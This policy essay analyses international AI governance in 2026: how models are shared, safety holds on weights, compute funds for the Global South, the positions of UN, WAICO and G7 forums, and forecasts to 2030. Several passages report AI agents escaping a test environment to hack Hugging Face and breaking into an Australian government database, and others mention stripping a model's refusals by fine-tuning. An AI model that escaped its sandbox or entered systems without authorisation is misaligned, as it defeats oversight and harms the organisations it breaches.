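A shared computing facility with a fixed budget has better prospects than either a universal right to computing power or a separate deal for every poor country. Its users would receive a measurable benefit, such as hours of chip time, and donors would know their bill in advance. The United States would object that the chips could be diverted, but an American operator could largely answer that objection by reporting who used them. Some governments would dislike this arrangement, though India eventually accepted a Cray supercomputer under American guard.

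## Sharing models and restricting them for safety

A government that obtains chips still needs a model to run on them, and developers decide who gets their models. In 2026 safety became a main reason for developers to withhold their strongest models. Many governments accepted that reason, but others suspected that it would leave them without access.

### Four ways to share a model

A developer can publish a model's weights, sell access over the internet, release it only to selected users, or keep it for itself. Suppose a hospital group in Ghana wants a model that turns doctors' spoken notes in Twi into written records.

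With open weights, the group can download a model once, train it further on its own recordings and keep its patients' data in Ghana. Nobody else can switch the model off, but the group has to run it itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven chips, and in practice a server of eight. At $50,000 per installed chip, the server costs $400,000 before electricity and staff.

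Paid access costs far less at first, because the developer runs the model and charges for each use. But the patients' data leaves the country, and the developer or its government can end the service. Uppsala University (2026) lists service restrictions, selective withholding of advanced abilities, and data theft as risks of depending on foreign frontier systems. A dependent country also gives up control over how the systems work and what values they embed. Open weights restore some of that control. Chinese models, for example, tend to avoid subjects that Beijing censors, but a user with the weights can retrain them.

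| Form of sharing | What a developing country gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A permanent copy to run and adapt | High running costs, and misuse that nobody can stop |
| Paid access | The use of a strong model without owning chips | Loss of service, and data held abroad |
| Limited release | Early use, if the developer or its government chooses it | Exclusion while others prepare |
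| No release | Only indirect benefits, such as a drug the developer discovers | A growing gap with the developer |

The forms of sharing also differ in how well a developer can prevent harm. A company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests and close a criminal's account. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training, without the company knowing.

### The three-month gap

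The best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

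These figures weaken the claim that the South is shut out of advanced AI. A university in Dhaka can download a model close to the one a paying customer in New York was using in September. But Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the full gap is wider.

A pause in closed-model releases would shrink the measured gap between open and closed models without helping the South. If closed developers released nothing new from December to June while open models kept improving at their usual rate, open models would match the best public closed model by March and be three months ahead of it by June. Meanwhile, the closed developers' private models would have kept improving.

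Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The two measures affect the South in opposite ways. Delaying training holds back the company as well as its customers and gives others time to catch up, while pausing release leaves the company with a model that others lack. Anthropic plans to wait only 14 days before using each new model in its own research on improving AI.

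The supply of open weights also depends on a few companies' commercial choices. A country keeps the models it has already downloaded, but no agreement entitles it to the next version. Developers of open models may also rely on closed ones. In 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that practice is common, a pause by American companies would also slow the development of open models.

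### Who gets the limited releases

The largest known refusal of access covered everyone outside the United States. In June 2026, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The concern was Mythos, a model Anthropic had developed to find software flaws so that defenders could repair them. Cybersecurity experts feared that attackers could use it to find the same flaws.

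The following week, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. European leaders asked for it openly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). She pointed out that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems.

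That argument is strong for Germany and much weaker for Malawi, whose banks could fail without much effect on New York. A scheme that selects partners by trust and interdependence would probably admit a few rich G77 members, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and leave out most others.

Britain has had narrower access, for testing. Its AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it had tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. A government that can test a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's or Washington's account of the danger.

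Exclusion from a limited release can do harm even if the excluded country later gets an equivalent model. Suppose a Kenyan mobile-payment company and an American bank have each written their own software. The bank gets a flaw-finding model in June and spends the next six months making repairs. Kenya is not on the list, so the company has to wait until an open model reaches the same level, which by Epoch AI's estimate would be December or January. Criminals can download that model on the same day, so the company, unlike the bank, gets no head start on its attackers. Admitting the company would have been a small burden for the developer, although every extra user adds some risk of a leak.

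### The case for restraint in September 2026

On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models.

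Finland and Norway launched an appeal on 21 September. Its full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
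- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses an agreed level of capability.

The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". But their specific requests would only help poorer countries judge models, and contain no commitment on using models or on computing power.

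Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed, although their companies make most of the leading models.

Two days later, France convened the Security Council for its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no country could contain the risks alone. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control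 risk* (2026) reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers the other proposals.

| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
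| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No company should build a system without strong evidence that people can keep it safe; common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that all states can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests and a notification system for serious incidents |
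| Clement Delangue, Hugging Face | Wider use of open-source AI; mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |

Licensing would be the most restrictive, since an authority could stop a model before anyone used it. Amodei's narrow agreements would restrict the South least, because few governments want to claim a right to make biological weapons with AI.

Delangue came closest to the South's position. He said the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers may be better equipped than defenders and that a handful of companies and countries have abilities that others lack. Each executive's advice suited his business. Hugging Face depends on developers who publish their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and could afford tests that might ruin a small competitor. This helps explain why Southern governments would be suspicious,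 though it does not make any of the executives wrong about the risks.

Governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). They also declared a common responsibility for building AI that is safe and "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

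### How Southern governments responded

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments, which show that the South has no common position on safety.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He warned that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). Because everyone would bear the risks, Dar said, the decisions could not rest with "a handful of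 companies or capitals". He wanted them made in open forums under the UN.

Dar's objection therefore applies more to withheld releases than to slower training, since a company that trains its next model more slowly does not hold anyone else back.

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, took a harder line the next day, reading out President Bola Tinubu's speech: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The speech, published in Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. It attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between countries. Nigeria did not oppose any particular safety rule, and it invited other countries to work with its young engineers.

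The knife is a poor comparison for the AI systems that worried the Security Council, because a knife cannot act on its own. The comparison fits misuse better, and misuse was half of Amodei's case.

| Position | Governments | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | AI must stay under human control |
| Restraint, if everyone decides | Pakistan, Barbados | Every state should help make the rules |
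| Access first | Bangladesh, DR Congo | The digital divide must not become an AI divide |
| Against fear or early regulation | Nigeria, Argentina | AI's benefits or private innovation should come first |
| National choice | India | Each nation may develop its own models for its own goals |

These positions overlap. Three days after President Cyril Ramaphosa's name appeared on the appeal, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, demanded an African stake in shaping the rules. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that Liberia warned the Security Council against both over-regulation and under-regulation.

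Governments that resisted controls also had different reasons. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to state power over innovators and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents. Others feared that rules would be imposed before their industries had developed. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at a conference in Shanghai in July that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

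South Africa and DR Congo both linked AI to their minerals, which suggests they are looking for leverage. DR Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, but most of that cobalt goes into batteries rather than AI chips, so withholding it would pressure AI companies only indirectly.

China used the division to its advantage. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" and asked for more open-source cooperation. In July another Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, had defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Open weights serve that policy because they give Southern users a free alternative to American services. But releasing them makes China a poor partner for anyone who wants to keep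 dangerous weights private.

### Testing each side against past cases

The history of nuclear controls supports Pakistan's position. The suppliers' private guidelines slowed some weapons programmes, so restriction can work for a time without Southern consent, but they also caused resentment that has lasted half a century. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal avoids part of this problem because its text is public and any country's leader can sign it, as those of five G77 members have. But it still asks for restraint without offering access to what it restricts.

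Past conflicts give less support to Dar's remedy, because most of the South's failed demands were for authority over what technology holders did. A UN majority that voted on how fast American laboratories may work would be seeking the same kind of authority, and the United States told the Security Council in September that it would not accept global governance of AI.

The ozone agreement suggests that payment can persuade countries to accept limits, and that the timing of the money matters as much as the amount. China and India joined only after the fund existed. The September proposals put the safety rules first and left the benefits for later. Bangladesh or the Democratic Republic of the Congo could reasonably wait to see the money before joining, as India did.

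The 1986 principles on satellite images suggest a different exchange, in which the South gives up a veto and gets access on equal terms. The equivalent for AI would be a published set of checks, such as proof of identity and a clean record of use, that applied equally in every country. A rule that allowed only verified laboratories to use a model's most advanced biology functions would meet this standard, but Trump's order to Anthropic would not, because it excluded people by nationality.

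But equal access is a weaker protection when security is at stake. Even with satellite images, the United States made exceptions to equal access for Afghanistan and Israel. Satellite operators kept to equal terms mostly because few images were dangerous, whereas AI developers withhold models because they consider them dangerous.

### Copies, substitutes and a disputed danger

Restraint is more fragile for AI than it was for CFCs. If one of ten equal producers had broken its promise to stop making CFCs, the other nine would still have delivered 90 per cent of the cut. With AI, one published copy of a model can undo everyone's restraint. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help to make a biological weapon, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights private for a year. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Nobody can recall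 the copies after a release, whereas a government can close an illegal CFC factory and the ozone layer will slowly recover.

The ozone fund could also calculate how much to pay. A refrigerator with a new coolant kept food just as cold, so the cost of switching was a new production line and some more expensive chemicals. AI has no comparable substitute. The ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so removing it makes a model worse at defence. Better filters come closest to a substitute, since they could let a developer sell the useful part of an ability and block the rest. Anthropic is waiting for such filters before it resumes general releases, and a fund could pay to extend them to languages such as Twi, in which developers have done less testing.

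Some countries could build their own models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and bring some of their researchers home, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably need much more investment. This would be an expensive substitute for shared models, and more realistic for countries like Canada or South Korea than for Malawi. It would also increase the number of developers that would have to show restraint.

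Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. China and India resisted giving up CFCs because of the cost of replacing them, not because they doubted that the chemicals did harm. With AI, Nigeria attributes much of the concern to distrust, and Argentina wants no rules until harm appears. The incidents of 2026 make it difficult to deny the danger outright, since an AI agent got into an Australian government system without anyone intending an attack. But these incidents caused limited damage, and a further argument is needed to conclude from them that humans could lose control of AI.

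The UN's scientific panel could help, as regular scientific assessments did for the ozone layer. Southern governments are more likely to believe a warning if their own scientists have tested the model. This is the best reason for the appeal's request that all regions have access to trusted evaluation.

### A bargain that could meet the four tests

In July 2026 an assembly that included Nobel laureates called for sharing AI's benefits and restraining its most destabilising uses (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*, 2026). A treaty could turn both aims into specific obligations.

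- **Holds on weights.** The United States, China and other members would require developers to test models above an agreed level of capability. If the tests showed a serious danger, the developer would keep the weights private for 12 months. The hold would end early if an equally capable open model appeared, and extending it would require new tests, with evaluators from the South taking part.
- **Restraint in the South.** Other members would stop companies and data centres on their territory from distributing or hosting weights under a hold, and would report serious incidents.
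- **Equal terms.** A developer that sold access to a held model would sell it to users in every member state at the same price and after the same checks. Any limited release for cyber defence would include one public security team from each member.
- **A fixed fund.** Donors would contribute about $320 million a year, roughly what the ozone fund now receives, to buy computing time. A committee with equal numbers of donors and recipients would run it.

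Divided equally among the G77's 134 members, the fund would give each about $2.4 million a year. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, each country could rent 137 chips around the clock, or 17 servers of the size the Ghanaian hospitals need. Its ministries and universities could then run a strong open model without buying the machines, though the money would not make any country an AI power.

The hold's time limit is meant to answer the charge of gatekeeping. Open models are about three months behind the frontier in general and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a restriction that lasted for years would probably do more to protect a company's sales than to keep people safe.

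| Test | How the bargain could pass |
|---|---|
| Concluded? | It takes effect once the United States, China and an agreed number of other states ratify it |
| Technology holders join and stay? | Developers keep their weights and gain customers, and donors know their bill in advance |
| Measurable access for the South? | Members can count chip hours, user accounts and security teams admitted |
| Lasts ten years? | The terms apply to whatever models are strongest at the time, so members need not renegotiate for each generation |

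The bargain is weakest on China's open models. Southern users would have to give up some models that they would otherwise get free, and Chinese companies would have to give up the policy of open release that has won them those users. The United States would have to trust Chinese laboratories to keep their weights private, and China would have to trust American companies to serve its citizens on equal terms. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on outsiders by banning trade in CFCs, but people can download a Chinese model without importing any goods. If either country stayed out, the fund and the equal terms could still work on a smaller scale, but the holds could not, because anyone could download the outsider's models.

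## How international AI governance could split

A bargain over model weights and computing time would need a forum where the United States and China can both make binding commitments. The two now meet on AI only in forums that cannot make binding decisions, except for the Security Council, where each has a veto. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a yearly discussion on AI. China has founded its own organisation, and the rich democracies do much of their work on AI governance through the G7 and the OECD.

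### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created, by consensus, a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and that the European Union welcomed the outcome. The United States let the AI text pass. At the same meeting it forced a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against, so it could have done the same over AI.

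When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

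The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report on existing research. They have no authority over governments or companies. The EU welcomed the appointments on behalf of its members and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain asked the panel to publish its working methods, and China wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Most of the states with advanced AI industries supported the panel, but the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, opposed it.

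The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 under co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. In their summary, the co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Human rights divided the speakers, but not strictly along North–South lines. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's statement or in Japan's. The EU and Australia did refer to human rights law. So did Uruguay when it spoke for itself, although it had also delivered the G77's statement. The commentary concluded that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. Past cases partly support this conclusion, because the South has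 had more success asking for access than for authority, but the Dialogue has no money to fund access.

A second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). According to the same article, including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

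### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a world organisation for AI at its annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join. A year later 29 states, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

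Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)).

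The countries that did not sign in July matter as much as those that did. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU's members and, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, India. Even if every signatory belonged to the G77, which several do not, they would make up only 28 per cent of its 134 members. The Shanghai conference drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many delegations left without signing.

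RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main tasks as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. China's foreign ministry adds practical help for developing countries to this list. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, calls the organisation "a cooperation body, not a rule-making one".

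Even voluntary standards can put commercial pressure on suppliers. If Laos, Kazakhstan and Togo all adopted a WAICO standard for exchanging medical data and wrote it into their hospital contracts, an American supplier would have to adapt its product or lose the sales, although no treaty required it to. China's influence over such standards will depend on WAICO's voting rules and on who funds the organisation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's aims and its seat in Shanghai, but no budget or voting rules.

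China has presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as an addition to the UN. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

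### The G7, the OECD and the summits

Rich states began writing AI rules before the UN did. The OECD has AI principles, and the G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of generative AI. In 2024 the United States, Britain and the EU signed a binding AI convention under the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations* noted that Russia and many major countries in Asia and the Middle East had not signed, though any state that accepts the terms can join.

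Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted a separate series of AI summits. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had the widest support. The National (2026) reported that 86 countries endorsed its declaration, which calls for wider access to AI resources and respect for national sovereignty. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Senegal among the endorsers, as well as France and Australia. The United States and China also endorsed it, in the same month that the United States voted against the UN panel.

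| Forum | United States | China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Opposed | Supports both | Report and discuss |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Set voluntary standards, train people |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Member | Outside | Publish a voluntary code |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Outside | Bind the states that ratify it |
| AI summits | Endorsed New Delhi declaration | Endorsed New Delhi declaration | Issue voluntary declarations |
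| Pax Silica, the supply-chain group | Founder | Outside | Coordinate chips and minerals among partners |

### The American refusal

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His reasons, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), were that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he did not want to stifle its growth. He also said the United States would lead the field safely by itself, with the Justice Department keeping watch.

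In February, the American delegate argued on legal grounds that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The delegate wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and warned against regulating technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The legal argument against a panel that only reviews research is weak. The argument about competition is stronger, because a country with a lead in AI has reason to fear rules written by a majority of countries without one. The United States rejected a mild telecommunications treaty in Dubai in 2012 for much the same reason, since it did not want the internet governed by a body in which countries vote.

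The refusal is also narrower than it sounds, because Washington objects to other governments controlling American AI. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing of it, and in June Trump himself restricted AI by ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its advanced models. Washington might still accept an agreement that it helped to write and that left enforcement to each government.

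### Comparison with UNESCO and Dubai

In the UNESCO crisis, the United States could threaten to withhold a quarter of UNESCO's budget, and Britain followed it out of the organisation. Withdrawal gives the United States less leverage over the UN's AI work because that work costs little. The UN appointed its AI panel even after the United States had stopped funding the UN as a whole.

The United States also has fewer allies on this question than it had in Dubai, where 54 other states, including most of those with large networks, declined to sign the treaty. In the February 2026 vote on the panel, only Paraguay sided with it. The comparison exaggerates US isolation, because the Dubai treaty was binding and the panel's reports are not. European governments that support the panel might still refuse a treaty that let a UN majority decide which models their companies could release. Jahangir and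 Hendrix report that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called in September for a UN convention on AI. Negotiations on one would show how far European support extends.

The Soviet Union could sponsor a draft declaration at UNESCO but could not offer a replacement for the Western news agencies. China already offers a substitute for American AI models, and its government can afford to host an international organisation and train officials, though Chinese companies are short of advanced chips.

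**Companies that want rules.** American publishers campaigned against UNESCO, and multinational companies had little to gain from the code on technology transfer. In September 2026, by contrast, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common tests and ways to report incidents. Their support could matter, as DuPont's did when it gave up CFCs before most governments had agreed to a complete ban. But the executives asked for safety rules, and neither asked for a duty to share technology, which much of the South wants.

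### Three possible outcomes

International AI governance could split into two parallel blocs. The American side would supply chips and closed models to approved partners, and the Chinese side would supply open models, its own chips and WAICO's standards. Countries would end up in one bloc because using both systems became too expensive or a supplier forbade it.

Whether a country should keep both American and Chinese suppliers depends on the extra cost and the risk of being cut off by one of them. Suppose Indonesia pays an extra $10 million a year to keep its public services able to run on either side's technology, and losing its only supplier without warning would cost it $200 million. Keeping both is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent a year (10/200). If the two sides' standards drifted apart and the extra cost rose to $40 million, the chance would have to exceed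 20 per cent. If Washington refused chips to anyone who also bought from Huawei, Indonesia could not keep both at any price.

So far most governments are avoiding a choice between powers. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge examined 327 policy documents from four groupings of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and found that their members rejected a binary choice. The documents date from 2015 to 2024, before WAICO or Pax Silica existed, and a policy paper commits a government to little. But Brazil and Indonesia have since acted consistently with this finding. Both signed the Shanghai agreement, and both still want American chips. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai sort Southern countries into four types by their aims and capacity. In their classification, most African Union members put development first, while India,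 Brazil and the Gulf states seek autonomy. Countries with such different aims are unlikely to join the same bloc.

**A weak universal forum could exist beside bilateral deals.** The Dialogue would meet every year and the panel would publish reports, while governments got their chips and models through separate agreements with Washington, Beijing or companies. This could happen without any new decision. The countries with the most to offer would focus on their own deals, leaving the forum's defence to the countries with the least power to strengthen it. Schoemaker describes the smaller arrangements as queues, in which countries with nothing to trade wait for computing power on terms they cannot set. The history of the Internet Governance Forum suggests that this outcome could last for decades.

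**A narrow safety agreement with access attached.** The United States and China would agree to require tests for one danger that both fear, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. Other states could join, and would help enforce the agreement in return for testing equipment or computing time. A second paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), based on 714 international documents, argues for cooperating on one subject at a time in this way, without first settling broad principles.

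A serious incident would be the most likely trigger for an agreement. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped bring about the Montreal Protocol two years later. But an incident could also push each side to guard its models more closely, as concern over Mythos did in June. The two powers might also drop access once they had what they needed, because neither requires the help of a country like Malawi to ban a weapon in its own laboratories. The South's best leverage would be that dangerous weights could be hosted on its territory.

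The weak forum is the most likely outcome at the end of 2030 (65 per cent), followed by parallel blocs (25 per cent) and the narrow agreement (10 per cent). These figures and those in the table below are the author's estimates.

### Eight forecasts

| Forecast | Probability (author's own estimate) | Past case behind it | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second Global Dialogue (3–4 May 2027) ends without a text that governments have negotiated and adopted | 85% | Internet Governance Forum | Governments adopt an agreed text in New York |
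| The United States and China both endorse the main declaration of the Geneva AI summit (21–22 June 2027) | 55% | 1986 satellite-imaging principles | Either declines, or the summit issues no declaration |
| By 31 December 2027 the G20 has adopted no common testing standard for frontier models | 85% | UN code on transnational corporations | All members accept one |
| By 31 December 2027 the United States has changed the list of five countries in its November 2026 chip rule, or replaced the rule | 80% | Cray sale to India | The rule still applies to the same five countries |
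| By 31 December 2027 the proposed Global Fund for AI has received less than $300 million | 90% | Digital Solidarity Fund | Donors have paid in $300 million or more |
| On 31 December 2027 the best open-weight model is at most six months behind the best public closed one | 70% | Free satellite images | A comparison of benchmark scores shows a longer gap |
| By September 2028 the United States has voted against the outcome of the Global Digital Compact review | 60% | 1982 vote on satellite television | The Assembly adopts it by consensus, or the United States abstains or votes in favour |
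| By 31 December 2030 the United States and China have not both joined a binding agreement that restricts dangerous AI and gives poorer countries access | 90% | Montreal Protocol | Both ratify one |

If the probabilities are well judged, about six of the eight forecasts should come true. Most of the forecasts depend on American policy, so if one is wrong, others are likely to be wrong too.

The estimate for the Geneva summit starts from the two summits held during Trump's second term. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later. Under Laplace's rule, one endorsement in two summits gives 50 per cent. The estimate is slightly higher because the Geneva summit is outside the UN and its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", puts innovation first. China endorsed both earlier declarations, so most of the uncertainty is about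 the United States.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a single set of global principles and standards. Principles are easier to agree on than standards, and the G20 already endorsed voluntary principles based on the OECD's in 2019. A common test would set the results companies had to reach, and the United States and China would both have to trust the people who ran it. The G7 and WAICO could end up with separate testing standards, much as the failure of the UN code on transnational corporations left several bodies with their own voluntary texts.

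The United States has changed its chip export rules often since January 2025, and the terms depend partly on politics. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East linked an easing of controls for the United Arab Emirates to its support in the conflict with Iran. Brazil or Malaysia could win an exemption in the same way, or lose access after a dispute with Washington. The forecast covers changes in either direction, so it could prove correct without access improving. A licence condition that barred a buyer from using Chinese chips would be the clearest sign that parallel blocs were forming.

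The UN's AI fund will probably raise less than $300 million, a tenth of its target. The Digital Solidarity Fund raised very little, and no large donor had a reason of its own to give more. One large gift from China or a Gulf state could prove this forecast wrong, since either might want the influence that came with it.

Whether the holders of AI models share the weights freely depends more on their own interests than on any agreement, as with free satellite images. China gains influence from free models, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) now lists support for open-source software among its tasks. The forecast that China will keep sharing its models would fail if Beijing decided that the strongest ones were too dangerous to publish, or if Chinese companies began to sell access as American companies do.

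Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation, by consensus in 2024. Its review falls in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, so it could run into 2028. It will be an early test for the secretary-general who takes office on 1 January 2027. Schoemaker argues that the review's scope will matter most. A broad review would compare all the rival arrangements, including WAICO and Pax Silica, in a forum where every state has a voice, while a narrow one would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. The United States would have more to object to in a broad review. A narrow one could pass by consensus, as the review of the World Summit on the Information Society did in December 2025. The United States voted against the panel two months later, which raises the estimate above 50%.

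The estimated chance of a safety agreement in the next four years is 10 per cent. The Montreal Protocol is the only strict success in the 62 years since UNCTAD began, and from that record the time-based version of Laplace's rule gives a four-year chance of 1 − (66/62)^−2, or about 12 per cent. The incidents of 2026 and the companies' requests for rules raise that figure, but the American refusal and the requirement that poorer countries get something countable from the deal lower it by slightly more. Much of the 10 per cent lies after January 2029, when a new American president takes office.
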